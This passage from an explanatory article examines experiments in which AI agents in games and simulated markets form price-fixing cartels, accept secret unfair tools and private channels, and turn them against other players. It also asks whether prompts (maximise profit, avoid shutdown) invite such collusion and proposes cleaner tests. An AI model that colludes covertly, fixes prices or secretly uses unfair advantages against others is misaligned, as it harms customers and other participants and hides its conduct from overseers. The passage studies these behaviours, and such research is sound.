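The objective may have influenced the other models even though their rates stayed at 100 per cent, because a model could become considerably less willing to accept and still accept every time. The test varied only whether the prompt explicitly told agents to maximise their own score. The rules still awarded points and eliminated players, so an agent without an explicit objective could easily infer that it was supposed to win.

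A more informative version would tell the agents to maximise the total for all four players. In Cleanup, an agent with that objective would have no reason to freeze a player who was cleaning the river, and it would have a reason to share any useful hint with everyone. If it still accepted a secret tool and used it against the others, an instruction to maximise its own score could not be the explanation. An opposite test would tell two agents to maximise their joint total, which would give them a reason to keep the alliance even when one could gain by leaving it.

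### Do the experiments invite collusion?

Critics can fairly say that these researchers practically ask for collusion. BusinessDay, a newspaper, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance in the vending machine test. Real companies also want profit, but they rarely tell an employee to do whatever it takes. The game's own designer offered Zeng and Rudzicz's agents a secret tool, which might suggest that using it was allowed.

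The Arena may not cleanly test how agents behave when told to maximise only their own score. The reference page *Andon Labs* quotes instructions telling agents in a game with Claude Mythos Preview that they were competing against one another and faced shutdown unless they were among the most profitable. This gives agents a reason to finish ahead of their rivals, and so to propose a price floor and then undercut it.

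Experiments without some of these invitations weaken the objection. Anthropic's sellers matched prices without any way to send messages. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped attributing the tools to the designer, all ten models that had accepted the hints still accepted them every time, and eight of the ten accepted the private channel at least 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate for the channel fell to 52 per cent, and the small Qwen2.5-7B's fell to zero. Most models also accepted unfair tools when they were not told to maximise anything.

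But each of these tests removed only one possible encouragement to collude. Anthropic's sellers had no channel but were still told to maximise profit, while the card players without that instruction still received an offer. In Colosseum, where the agents had no rivals and the prompts didn't mention collusion, a side channel alone didn't reliably change their choices. This fits the idea that rivalry or having an individual score matters, but the tasks and models differed too much for a direct comparison.

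Some models don't collude even when invited to. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 formed no cartels in a game where Opus 5 always had. Prompts can also discourage collusion. When the offer of a secret tool raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to 0–16 per cent among the larger of the twelve models, though three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

None of these experiments switched sellers from separate scores to a shared one while keeping the market, the messages and the rest of the prompt the same. In such an experiment, prices might differ little in the middle of the game, because sellers with separate scores can already collude when they expect to meet again. The difference should be clearer in the last round, when sellers with separate scores have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Sellers who share a score have no such incentive, so customers would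 still pay the high price.
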